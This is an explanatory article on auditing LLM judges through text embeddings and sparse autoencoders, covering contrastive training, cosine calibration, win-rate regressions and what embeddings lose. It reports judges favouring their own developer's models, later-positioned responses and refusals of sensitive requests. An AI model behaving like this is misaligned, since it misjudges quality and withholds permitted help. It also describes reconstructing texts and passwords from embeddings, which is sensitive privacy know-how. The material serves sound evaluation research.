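# What off-the-shelf text embeddings fail to encode, and the evaluator biases this hides

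## Judges, text embeddings and sparse autoencoders

A judge is a language model used to evaluate language model responses, either by picking the better of two or by scoring one. Human ratings are expensive and hard to obtain, while a judge can compare tens of thousands of response pairs. Developers use the verdicts to rank models and also train models on the responses the judge picked. Through this training, the next model learns any judge bias unrelated to quality, such as a bias toward longer responses.

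Earlier work established that LLM judges tend to favour responses in a particular position, longer responses, and responses from models similar to themselves. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) measured the last of these biases in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, finding that OpenAI's gpt-5.1 preferred responses from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than human raters did. Judges and humans agreed about 70% of the time on general conversations, but on academic and legal questions from Reddit, gpt-5.1 agreed with the site's users only about 30% of the time.

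An embedding-based audit looks for judge biases that nobody suspected, whereas researchers found the older ones by testing for biases they already had in mind. The auditor turns each response into a text embedding, extracts human-readable features, and checks which features predict the judge's choices. This method cannot find biases that depend on information the embedding leaves out. If two responses differ only in one date and get nearly the same vector, the audit has almost no information to explain why the judge chose the one with the right date.

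### Contrastive training

A text embedding is a vector, or fixed-length list of numbers, that a trained encoder assigns to a text so that related texts get nearby vectors. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 numbers for any text, whether a sentence or a page. An off-the-shelf embedding comes from a general-purpose encoder used as released. The encoder is usually an ordinary language model that has been further trained, using contrastive learning, to match texts that belong together.

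Take three sentences. The first is a question, "How do I stop bread from sticking to the tin?" The second answers it: "Butter the tin and dust it with flour." The third is "The central bank raised interest rates in March." Training adjusts the encoder so that the question's vector moves towards the answer (the positive) and away from the sentence about the bank (the negative). The usual loss, InfoNCE, treats this as a multiple-choice problem:

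$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s(q,p_j^-)/\tau}}$$

Here *q* is the question, *p*⁺ the positive, each *p*ⱼ⁻ a negative, and *s* the similarity of two vectors, normally the cosine (defined below). The temperature τ sets how much a small gap in similarity counts. If the question has a similarity of 0.70 to the answer and 0.20 to the bank sentence, and τ is 0.1, the fraction is 0.993 and the loss is 0.007, so there is almost nothing left to correct. Replacing the bank sentence with "Bread sticks to the tin when the dough is too wet", which has a similarity of 0.65 to the question, lowers the fraction to 0.62 and raises the loss to 0.47. The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) explains that *hard negatives* like this one force an encoder to learn finer distinctions, while distant negatives give it only a weak signal.

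What the encoder learns therefore depends on which pairs count as related and which texts are treated as unrelated, called negatives. In *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained the E5 encoders on about 270 million pairs, filtered from about 1.3 billion found on the web. These included Reddit posts paired with comments, questions with upvoted answers, titles with their passages, and paper titles with their abstracts. Other encoders learn from paraphrases, or from search queries and the documents that match them. For negatives, Wang and colleagues used the passages from the other pairs in the same batch of 32,768.

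When the other passages are on unrelated matters, the subject and a few shared words are normally enough to pick out the right one. Registering whether an answer is correct or its argument holds seldom helps. A comment that contradicts a post is as good a positive example as one that agrees with it. *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports a version of this problem at OpenAI. With longer training, the encoder improved at search and classification but got worse at rating how similar two sentences are. The paper suggests that search and sentence similarity may conflict as aims, since a sentence and its negation can both be relevant to a search without being similar in meaning.

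Theory supports this worry, though the work is on images. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved that, under idealised assumptions, an encoder can reach the same minimum InfoNCE loss whether it keeps or discards a given property. They then trained 33 encoders on pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss recognised colour better but shape and texture worse. Harder negatives improved recognition of shape and texture but worsened recognition of colour.

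Developers add harder examples in later stages of training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned E5 partly on natural language inference data, in which people marked whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and used the contradictions as hard negatives. Each such example included one contradiction and six randomly drawn sentences. In *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues generated about 150 million training pairs with a language model instead of collecting them, which let them specify the task and difficulty of each pair. The loss has hardly changed. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) still uses InfoNCE, in three stages that train first on broad pairs, then on retrieval with hard negatives, and then on a mixture of tasks.

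These additions have not removed the influence of shared wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that compares a sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that uses much the same words but means something different. Models trained to bring related texts together still made errors when the distractor shared enough words with the sentence. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) proves that averaged word vectors preserve a document's mixture of topics. The proof assumes that topics generate the text and covers an older kind of embedding built on word co-occurrence, so it is only indirect evidence that contrastive encoders do the same. Their training allows them to lose negation or correctness but doesn't require it, so only tests of those particular properties can show whether the loss happened.

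### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

For *a* = (3, 4) and *b* = (4, 3), the dot product is 3·4 + 4·3 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For *a* and (−4, 3), the dot product is zero, and so is the cosine. The cosine depends only on direction, so doubling a vector doesn't change it. Many encoders scale every vector to length one, in which case the cosine also determines the length of the embedding difference (response A's vector minus response B's), which is √(2 − 2cos). If two responses have a cosine of 0.96, the difference available to an audit has length of about 0.28.

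The similarity that a cosine of 0.8 represents depends on the encoder, so it can't be read as "80% similar". *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) tested six common encoders on the STS Benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs rated by people for similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, a cosine of 0.8 matched an average human rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another, although the encoders ranked the pairs about equally well.

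| Encoder | Rank correlation with human ratings | Share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% |
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% |

People rated 24.5% of the same pairs at 0.8 or higher. Tacheny attributes part of the spread to training choices, including E5's temperature of 0.01. At that temperature, a similarity gap of 0.05 lowers the loss as much as a gap of 0.5 does at a temperature of 0.1, so an encoder can do well in training while keeping all its scores in a narrow, high band.

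Calibration corrects the scale of cosine scores. For each encoder, Tacheny fitted an increasing function from cosine to human rating on 5,749 pairs and tested it on 1,379 others. The average gap between score and rating fell from as much as 0.359 to between 0.013 and 0.039. But an increasing function never changes the order of two pairs, so if an encoder scores a sentence as closer to its negation than to its paraphrase, it will still do so after calibration.

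The human scale is also biased. Cao (2025) points out in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* that its definitions rest mainly on topic: 0 means different topics, 0.2 means the same topic without equivalence, and only the upper steps concern details. Two texts with opposite meanings can therefore score 0.7 even when the cosine is well calibrated to this scale. It is safer to compare a cosine only with other cosines from the same encoder.

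### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in an embedding mean little to a reader. One concept spreads over many of them, and each number takes part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this mixing by rebuilding each vector from a few active units out of a larger set. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, made one of the first applications of the method to text embeddings. In simplified notation their network is

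$$h = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\sigma(W_e x + b_e)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d h + b_d$$

The encoder half multiplies the embedding *x* by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple function σ, for instance one that turns negative values into zero. This gives each unit an activation. The top-*k* step keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero: with *k* = 2, the activations (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2) become (0.9, 0, 0.6, 0). The decoder half then adds up the directions that belong to the surviving units, each in proportion to its activation, to produce the reconstruction *x̂*. (The encoder half of an SAE is a different thing from the text encoder that made the embedding.)

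Training minimises the reconstruction loss

$$L = \frac{1}{d}\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha L_{aux}$$

where *d* is the length of the embedding. The second, smaller term puts units that have stopped activating to work on the remaining error, so that they do not go to waste. O'Neill and colleagues trained on the embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts in astrophysics and machine learning, mostly with 3,072 to 9,216 units, of which 16 to 64 were active at a time.

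To label each unit, O'Neill and colleagues showed a language model the five abstracts that activated it most and some that did not activate it. A second model, given only the label, predicted whether the unit would activate on unseen abstracts. The median correlation between its confidence and whether the unit activated was 0.85 to 0.98 in astrophysics but 0.65 to 0.71 in machine learning, so labels can be less accurate in one field than in another. Some units responded to things other than topics, such as humorous writing or critiques of scientific theories. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, found similar variety in E5 embeddings of Wikipedia sentences, with units for the critical reception of films and albums, for rhyme schemes and for the number 21. One unit combined a football club, a warship and a Greek hero, all named Ajax.

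Shin and Kim's SAE, with 12,288 units and 32 active at a time, explained 92.6% of the variance in the embeddings. That is a good reconstruction, but the loss measures only the size of the error. A property that changes the vector only slightly can be entirely in the unexplained 7.4%, even if it determines a judge's choice.

Researchers more often train SAEs on a language model's internal activations, the vectors that pass between its layers as it processes a text. The model produces one for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, and later layers compute with it, so changing a feature there can change what the model writes. A text embedding is a single vector for the whole text and the final output of a separate encoder. O'Neill and colleagues could change which papers a search returned by altering the embedding's features, but a judge doesn't use the embedding to make its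 decision, so a feature that predicts the judge's choices is only correlated with them. The SAEs in audits can also be far smaller. Wedgwood and colleagues used one with 32 units, many fewer than the embedding's dimensions.

### Probes, contrast pairs and AUC

An SAE finds whatever structure is prominent in the vectors, whereas a probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read one chosen property from them while the text encoder stays fixed. Neelakantan and colleagues compared several ways of reading from the same embeddings whether a film review was positive. Choosing the label, "positive" or "negative", whose embedding was nearer to the review's gave 88.1% accuracy, and a linear probe gave 95.7%. The probe recovered information that similarity alone had missed, so a poor result from cosine similarity does not prove that a property is absent. A probe's failure is stronger evidence,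 though a more flexible classifier might still succeed.

To make sure a probe detects the intended property and not the topic, researchers use pairs of texts that differ only in that property, called contrast pairs. Cao gives the example of "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white".

The AUC (area under the ROC curve) measures how well a predictor, such as a probe, separates two groups. It is the chance that the predictor scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negative cases score 0.6 and 0.2, the positive case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75. Because only the order of the scores matters, AUCs can be compared across encoders tested on the same cases, while raw cosines cannot.

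## Running an embedding-based audit of a judge

Wedgwood and colleagues took most of their procedure from a study of human raters, *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026). Movva, Milli and colleagues wanted to find out which properties of a response lead people to choose it, without guessing them in advance. The first version of their study appeared in October 2025 and covered seven collections of human preferences. Wedgwood and colleagues applied the same method to the choices of three judges and kept the human choices for comparison.

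### Measurable and expressed preferences

Each entry in a preference dataset consists of a prompt *p*, two responses *r*ᴬ and *r*ᴮ, and a label *y* for the preferred response. Movva and colleagues write the process that produces an entry as

$$\Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = \Pr(p)\,\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\,\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

Each example in a preference dataset has a prompt, two responses generated by one or more models, and a label recording which response a rater picked. A *measurable preference* is a property that varies between the two responses, so it depends only on the prompts and responses. An *expressed preference* is a property that also predicts the label. Movva and colleagues give the example of responses that emphasise secular or traditional values. If both responses in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, we can't tell from the labels which kind the raters prefer.

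The way responses are generated therefore limits what an audit can reveal about a judge. Participants in two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the topic at all. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with "diverse values", and these differed in content, such as whether they discussed environmental issues or social justice. An audit on PRISM pairs could reveal a lot about how a judge treats refusals, but little about how it treats environmental advice.

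### Selecting the pairs

Wedgwood and colleagues combined pairs from several human preference datasets. They kept one entry per prompt, removed non-English conversations, and cut longer conversations to their first turn. They then removed every prompt that called for an objectively correct answer, which left 27,734 pairs.

Wedgwood and colleagues applied the rule about correct answers by having a language model read each exchange and decide whether the reply required a subjective judgement. They kept requests for opinions, advice or creative writing and excluded requests for definitions, calculations, technical explanations or facts. They reasoned that when a question has a right answer, the main criterion will be whether the response is correct, and that correctness is "unlikely to be analyzable by concept extraction techniques".

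Movva and colleagues had already filtered out maths and coding questions in this way and kept the ambiguous cases (one of their appendices says they removed the subjective entries instead, which looks like a slip). Their reason was that text embeddings are "unlikely to encode correctness". Both statements are expectations, not measurements. The only support Movva and colleagues offer is that a model trained directly on the responses predicts choices better than the features do, a gap that correctness may partly explain.

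The audit therefore covers only conversations where the choice between responses depends on taste or judgement. It can't show how a judge treats a wrong date or a faulty proof, although a bias there would be the easiest to recognise as an error. The filter is also based on what the prompt asks for, so responses to a subjective prompt can still contain factual mistakes. For example, a request for advice about a landlord counts as subjective, but one response might misstate the notice period. If the judge picks the other response because it is accurate, the pair stays in the data, and the audit must attribute the choice to some other feature or leave it unexplained.

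### Collecting the verdicts

The three judges were OpenAI's gpt-5.1, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4.5 and Google's gemini-3-flash-preview. Each received the standard pairwise prompt from JudgeBench, an existing benchmark for judges, with the two responses in random order. Simple counts of the answers already revealed a bias:

| | gpt-5.1 | claude-sonnet-4.5 | gemini-3-flash-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
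| Agreement with human raters | 70.0% | 68.0% | 70.5% |
| Average agreement with the other two judges | 81.9% | 81.8% | 82.6% |
| Chose the second response | 53.1% | 61.2% | 52.1% |

Human raters chose the second response almost exactly half the time. All three judges chose it significantly more often, and for Claude the excess over an even split is about 3,100 pairs. A response's embedding could not have encoded its position, because position is not a property of the text. Measuring gpt-5.1's preference for responses from OpenAI models also requires no embedding, only a record of which model wrote each response. SAE features might capture part of that preference indirectly if OpenAI's models have a recognisable style, but it would appear as a preference for the style.

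The judges also agreed with one another more often than they agreed with people. This suggests that they share some preferences that people don't have, and the rest of the procedure is meant to identify those preferences.

### Extracting features

Wedgwood and colleagues embedded each response with text-embedding-3-small and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. An SAE with 32 units then reconstructed this difference from about four active units. The settings come from Movva and colleagues, who adapted the usual SAE to work on differences.

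An ordinary SAE sets negative activations to zero. With an embedding difference, a zero could then mean either that the responses do not differ in some property or that response B has more of it. Movva and colleagues found that such SAEs wasted units by learning the same concept twice, once for each response, so they allowed negative activations. If a unit represents bulleted lists, an activation of +0.8 means that response A has more of them, −0.8 means that response B does, and zero means that the unit registers no difference.

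The limit of four active units per pair is an average. During training, the SAE keeps the largest activations across a batch of pairs, so in a batch of 100 pairs it keeps 400, and a pair whose responses differ in many ways can use more than four. The loss adds the reconstruction error from the first eight units alone to the error from all 32. This encourages the SAE to learn both broad and fine differences, with the broad ones among the first eight units.

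SAEs for the internal activations of language models can have tens of thousands of units. Movva and colleagues argue that far fewer are enough here, because two responses to the same prompt differ in only a small number of ways. When they raised the number of units from 32 to 128, the share of features that were both well described and distinct from one another fell from 39.3% to 29.2%, and predictions of human choices did not improve. But the number of distinct features still rose, from 24 to 72 on Community Alignment. An auditor who stops at 32 units therefore gets a shorter, cleaner list but misses two thirds of the distinct features in that dataset.

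The SAE uses only the responses, not the prompts. Movva and colleagues found that adding the prompt improved predictions only slightly on average, perhaps because a response often implies what the user asked for. The gain was larger on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments of which of two responses is more helpful or harmless, so the prompt may matter more for some kinds of conversation.

Wedgwood and colleagues compared the SAE with other ways of extracting features, including principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. PCA describes each pair using every component rather than just a few, so a single component can mix several properties. They also trained networks that learn 32 features directly from the judge's choices. The SAE produced far more interpretable features than the alternatives and remained competitive at predicting the judges'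 choices.

### Describing and testing the features

An SAE unit is initially an unlabeled column of numbers. To describe one, Movva and colleagues took five pairs from the top 5% of its activations and asked GPT-5 which concept most clearly distinguished the two responses. They repeated this five times with different pairs and kept the description that scored highest on a fidelity test. Wedgwood and colleagues used the same prompt for their descriptions.

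In the fidelity test, a language model receives a description and a series of held-out pairs, and decides which response in each pair has more of the property described. Its answer counts as +1 for response A, −1 for response B and 0 for neither. Fidelity is the correlation between these answers and the unit's activations. If the activations on four pairs are 0.8, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.6, and the answers are +1, −1, 0 and −1, the fidelity is 0.99. Wedgwood and colleagues tested each description on 100 held-out pairs, and Movva and colleagues used 300. In Wedgwood and colleagues' test, the model reads the two responses but not the prompt, so it has to decide which response better fits a description such as "answers the question directly" without knowing the question.

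In this test, 18 of the 32 SAE features were interpretable, compared with 4 of 32 for PCA. Movva and colleagues got a similar result on human preference data. On average across their seven datasets, 19.6 of 32 SAE features were interpretable, compared with 4.9 for PCA and 12.7 for the 32 individual embedding dimensions with the highest variance. SAE features beat PCA in both studies, but the studies share an encoder and much of their method.

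A description can pass the test and still be a loose guide to when the feature activates. Movva and colleagues kept every feature whose correlation was statistically significant after a correction for the number of features. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average over all SAE features was 0.33. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions "only a starting point" and recommend reading pairs with a range of activations before drawing conclusions.

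They also checked the features against explanations that some raters in Community Alignment had written for their preferences. The SAE had no access to these explanations. Across 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, while 33.3% matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features. The gap is good evidence that the features correspond to things raters noticed. It doesn't show whether raters liked or disliked those things, because the language model that did the matching was told to ignore this. The high rate for inactive features also shows that a broad description can easily match a short explanation.

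In another check, three machine learning researchers from outside the team rated 47 features that significantly predicted human choices in five datasets. By median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. Movva and colleagues call this a basic "sniff test", which seems right because there were only three raters and the features had already passed a statistical filter.

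The most practical evidence comes from LMArena, a site where users vote between the responses of two models. The SAE found a feature there for refusing requests, and users usually voted against the refusal, even when the other response was harmful. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs on which this feature was strongest, then trained a reward model, which scores responses, on the corrected data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of a standard benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its results on other questions did not change significantly. This is good evidence that the feature identified the right pairs.

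Movva and colleagues tested whether the features depend on the encoder by repeating the procedure on HH-RLHF with an encoder based on ModernBERT. They matched each original feature to the new feature with the most similar description and judged the pairs to be very similar. Most of the five examples they print support this, but one matches a feature for withholding instructions for harmful or rude actions with a feature for brief responses without specific details. Agreement between encoders is also weak evidence that nothing is missing. If both encoders were trained on pairs of related texts, both may have lost the same properties, and their features would still agree.

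### The win-rate difference

The last step relates the features to the verdicts. The earlier steps don't use the verdicts, so Wedgwood and colleagues could compare the same set of features with the choices of all three judges and the human raters. For each feature, they calculated the win-rate difference, which is how much a response's predicted chance of being chosen changes when the feature points towards it rather than away from it, with length held constant.

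For a feature *j*, they keep only the pairs on which it is active. Let *D*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the activation on pair *i* is positive and 0 if it is negative. Let *x*ᵢ be the difference in word count between the responses, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then fit a logistic regression:

$$\Pr(y_i = 1) = \sigma(\alpha_j + \beta_j D_{ij} + \gamma_j x_i)$$

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if the judge chose the response that a positive activation points to, and σ is the logistic function, σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which turns any number into a probability. The coefficient β measures the effect of the feature and γ the effect of length. The intercept α absorbs a constant lean towards one side. The win-rate difference is the average change in the predicted probability when *D* goes from 0 to 1:

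$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{i \in I_j}\big[P_i(1) - P_i(0)\big]$$

where *I*ⱼ is the set of pairs on which the feature is active, and *P*ᵢ(1) and *P*ᵢ(0) are the probabilities that the regression predicts for pair *i* with *D* set to 1 and to 0. Suppose α = −0.2, β = 0.6 and γ = 0.3. For two responses of equal length, the predicted chance is σ(−0.2) = 0.45 when the feature points away from a response and σ(0.4) = 0.60 when it points towards it, a difference of 15 percentage points. For a response that is longer by one standard deviation, the chances are 0.52 and 0.67, so the difference is slightly smaller. Averaging over all the pairs gives Δ. Wedgwood and colleagues repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the pairs and reported a 90% confidence interval.

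A win-rate difference compares responses that have more of a property than their rival with responses that have less, and it covers only the pairs on which the feature is active. A difference of 15 points therefore does not mean that adding the property to a response raises its chances of winning by 15 points. In Movva and colleagues' results for LMArena, refusing a request had a win-rate difference of −31 points but occurred in only 16% of the pairs. Formatting with headings, lists and bold type had a smaller difference, +19 points, but occurred in 45%.

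Each regression contains only one feature and length, so when two features tend to occur together, the estimated effect of each can include the other's. Controlling for length also removes a known bias of judges from the results. Movva and colleagues treat this control as optional, and without it, features related to length appear among the expressed preferences.

Even an accurate description with a large win-rate difference can mislead. On Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability had a difference of −34 points, probably because raters were rejecting irrelevant answers. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that the responses brought up sustainability where it had no bearing on the request. When a beginner asked for help building a website, for example, one response recommended choosing a hosting company that runs on renewable energy. Without reading the pairs,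 an auditor could mistake the result for hostility to environmental concerns, although 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these choices could still learn to avoid the subject where it does matter.

### What the judges preferred

The audit confirmed an earlier finding that judges favour refusals of sensitive requests more than people do. The size of this gap depends on which people the judge is compared with. LMArena users voted heavily against refusals, whereas HH-RLHF raters marked responses down by 14 points for going along with violent or illegal requests. A judge that looks overcautious compared with LMArena users could therefore look ordinary compared with HH-RLHF raters.

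Wedgwood and colleagues also report trends that earlier work had not described. The judges leaned towards responses that emphasise concreteness and empathy in approaching new situations. The win-rate difference shows that judges and people weigh this property differently, but not whether the judges are at fault.

Two further analyses used questions from the Reddit communities askacademia and legaladvice. The judges were biased towards detail and formality in academic advice, and against legal advice that promotes active steps, such as calling the police or filing a lawsuit. The legal result best illustrates what the method can add, because a researcher working from the usual list of judge biases would be unlikely to test for it.

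The human side of these two comparisons is harder to interpret. The judge, gpt-5.1, agreed with Reddit users only about 30% of the time. Random choice between two responses would agree 50% of the time, so the judge usually picked the response that users liked less. Reversing all its verdicts would have raised agreement to about 70%, the level the judges reached on general conversations.

Reddit users may really have opposite tastes. Movva and colleagues found that they favour anecdotes and encouragement over practical guidance (+10 points) and informal language or slang (+7), which conflicts with a judge's preference for detail and formality. But these effects seem too small to explain such a large reversal, and direct, on-topic answers did well with human raters in all the datasets. Another explanation is that the human labels for these communities may have been reversed, which would turn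 70% agreement into exactly 30%. It would also reverse the sign of every human win-rate difference on the two datasets, so some of the reported disagreements between judges and people would really be agreements. The judges' own win-rate differences would not change. Until someone has checked the labels, the claim that judges favour formal academic advice is safer than the claim that they favour it more than people do.

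### Finding preferences that nobody listed

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) makes the main argument for using an SAE here, in response to a series of disappointing results. One evaluation it discusses tested SAEs on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A classifier trained on the SAE's features did no better than one trained directly on the language model's activations. Another evaluation used 500 concepts and found that simpler methods, including asking a language model, were better than SAEs at detecting a concept in a text. Such results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAE research a lower priority.

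Peng and colleagues point out that in all these tasks the researcher names the concept at the start. An SAE is at a disadvantage there, because its reconstruction contains less information than the original vector. They argue that SAEs are more useful when the researcher wants to find the concept. Their main example is a study of news headlines that trained an SAE on text embeddings and selected the features that predicted how many readers engaged with a headline. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, and raters found them more helpful. Auditing a judge is the same kind of task, except that the features predict the judge's choice instead of readers' engagement.

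Peng and colleagues add that a researcher can check a concept once it has a name. For example, if a feature suggests that a judge dislikes advice to call the police, the auditor can have people or a language model mark every response that contains such advice, then test whether the judge chooses those responses less often. This test doesn't use the SAE's activations, so an unreliable feature does limited damage. It is a good defence against false discoveries but gives no protection against omissions, because an auditor can only check a concept that the SAE has produced.

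Peng and colleagues acknowledge two objections. Some researchers think the important problems, such as steering a model's behaviour, start from known concepts. Others think the distinction between known and unknown concepts is too sharp, since newer SAE methods have done better on known ones. Neither objection counts against using SAEs in an audit. A bigger reservation is that Movva and Emma Pierson co-wrote the position paper, the headline study and *What's in My Human Feedback?*, so the three do not provide independent support.

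Searching for unlisted preferences also doesn't require embeddings. In Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method, a language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles that might explain the choices. Movva and colleagues compared it with their own method, using the ten leading features from each on five datasets. Their method had 43 features out of 50 that significantly predicted human choices, compared with 28 out of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. With all the features in the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21. Inverse Constitutional AI produced more general principles and missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe responses and for formatting. But it did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where it had eight significant features in the joint regression and their method had four. Both methods contributed significant features when combined, so each found preferences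 that the other missed.

More recent methods also have a language model read the responses. Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, use one to identify the concepts that separate chosen from rejected responses, and *BiasScope* (2026) uses one to search for unknown biases in judges. *Auditing the Judge* also criticises reliance on lists of known biases, but grounds its search in human evaluations. A model that reads the full text has access to dates, negations and steps of an argument that an embedding may have lost. It can still overlook them, and it may miss the same things as the judge being audited.

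## Where a preference can drop out of the audit

Both audits left out questions with right answers because the researchers expected embeddings to encode correctness poorly. The audit computes its features from the encoder's embeddings of the texts, so if the encoder drops the property that decided the judge's choice, no later step can recover it.

### The information bound

Information theory makes this argument exact. The *mutual information* between the judge's verdict *Y* and some data *X*, written *I*(*Y*; *X*), is the average number of bits by which knowing *X* reduces our uncertainty about *Y*. If a judge picks response A in half of all pairs, we start with one bit of uncertainty about each verdict. Let *T* be the texts, *E* their embeddings and *F* the features. Since *F* depends on the texts only through *E*, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality gives

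$$I(Y;F) \le I(Y;E) \le I(Y;T)$$

Processing the texts can discard information about the verdict but can't add any. Suppose a judge always picks the response with the right date, so the texts supply the full bit of information about its verdict. If the encoder gives the two responses distinguishable vectors in only half of the pairs, the embeddings and any features computed from them supply at most half a bit. A larger SAE or a different extraction method can't raise that limit.

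The bound limits how much information the features contain, not how easily a particular classifier can use it. A logistic regression trained on few examples may predict better from 32 features than from 1,536 raw numbers, although the features contain no more information. The bound also covers only the features' activations. The language model that writes their descriptions reads the responses themselves, so it can name a property that the embedding doesn't encode. The fidelity test should normally reject such a description, because the unit's activations won't follow the property on new pairs.

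The inequality also doesn't show whether the encoder has discarded anything. Two different texts almost never get exactly the same 1,536 numbers. A property is certain to be absent only when the encoder never processes it, for instance when it cuts off a long text at its maximum length or converts capital letters to lower case. Otherwise the embedding may contain a very small trace of the property, which matters only if someone can read it.

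### Reconstructing texts from their embeddings

Rebuilding a text from its vector is one way to find out how much of the text the vector preserves. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called Vec2Text. One model, trained on texts and their embeddings, makes a first guess at the text. The encoder embeds this guess, and a second model compares the result with the target embedding and writes a corrected text. The method can repeat this correction for 50 rounds, keeping the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the target.

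With the GTR-base encoder and 32-token passages, the first attempt never recovered a passage exactly, but 50 rounds with a search over several candidates recovered 92% of passages word for word. Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the experiment with the published model and recovered 94%. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, Morris and colleagues recovered 60.9% of passages at 32 tokens and 8.0% at about 81 tokens.

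One of their examples shows how little a factual error can change the cosine. The original sentence says a painter was born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. After two rounds, the reconstruction gave the date as 18 August and the town as "Egeland", yet its cosine with the target was 0.99. Further rounds corrected both details, so the embedding did distinguish them from the errors, but the difference in cosine was only about 0.01.

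Small changes to the vector remove much of this detail. Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in the embedding. Search quality fell by only 2%, but BLEU, a score for matching word sequences, fell to 13% of its original value. When Seputis and Langerak rounded each number to 8 bits, BLEU on a collection of arguments fell from 59.1 to 19.0, while search quality stayed the same.

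The noise result is partly due to the decoder (the models that rebuild the text), which was trained only on clean vectors. Along any single direction, this noise has a typical size of 0.01, whereas two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.99 are 0.14 apart. A classifier that used the direction between the two vectors could still tell them apart despite the noise.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied Vec2Text to text-embedding-3-small, the encoder used in the judge audit. With up to five rounds of correction, ignoring capital letters, they recovered these shares of texts exactly:

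| Type of text (60 to 80 characters) | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 24.5% |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% |

These texts have only about a dozen words, and the figures come from one training run. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the decoder with a shuffled or missing embedding, so we don't know how much it filled in from familiar phrasing such as "What are the symptoms of...". They also did not measure the recovery of names and numbers separately. This matters for factual correctness, since a decoder can produce the right date just because that date is likely.

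Passwords are a better test of what the vector itself contains because they are harder to guess from familiar phrasing. Seputis and Langerak recovered 36% of weak passwords, such as "sandy13", and 4% of strong ones from their text-embedding-ada-002 embeddings. The encoder therefore preserves the spelling of some strings that have little meaning.

### Limits for long texts

Judges often compare responses of several hundred words, but reconstruction has worked poorly even on much shorter texts. On four collections with texts of about 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, Morris and colleagues reached BLEU scores of 14.5 to 22.8, and Seputis and Langerak reached 7.9 to 14.8.

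Other methods also lose the wording of longer texts. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) tested its method on an encoder called Contriever. The word-overlap score stayed around 50 out of 100 for texts of 16 to 128 tokens, while the cosine between the reconstruction and the original fell from 0.81 to 0.73. *Rep2Text* (2025) reports results for a language model's internal vector for the last token of a text. This is not a text encoder's embedding, but it also has to summarise the text in one vector. Word overlap fell from 0.46 at 16 tokens to 0.30 at 256, where a topic-preservation score was still 0.68.

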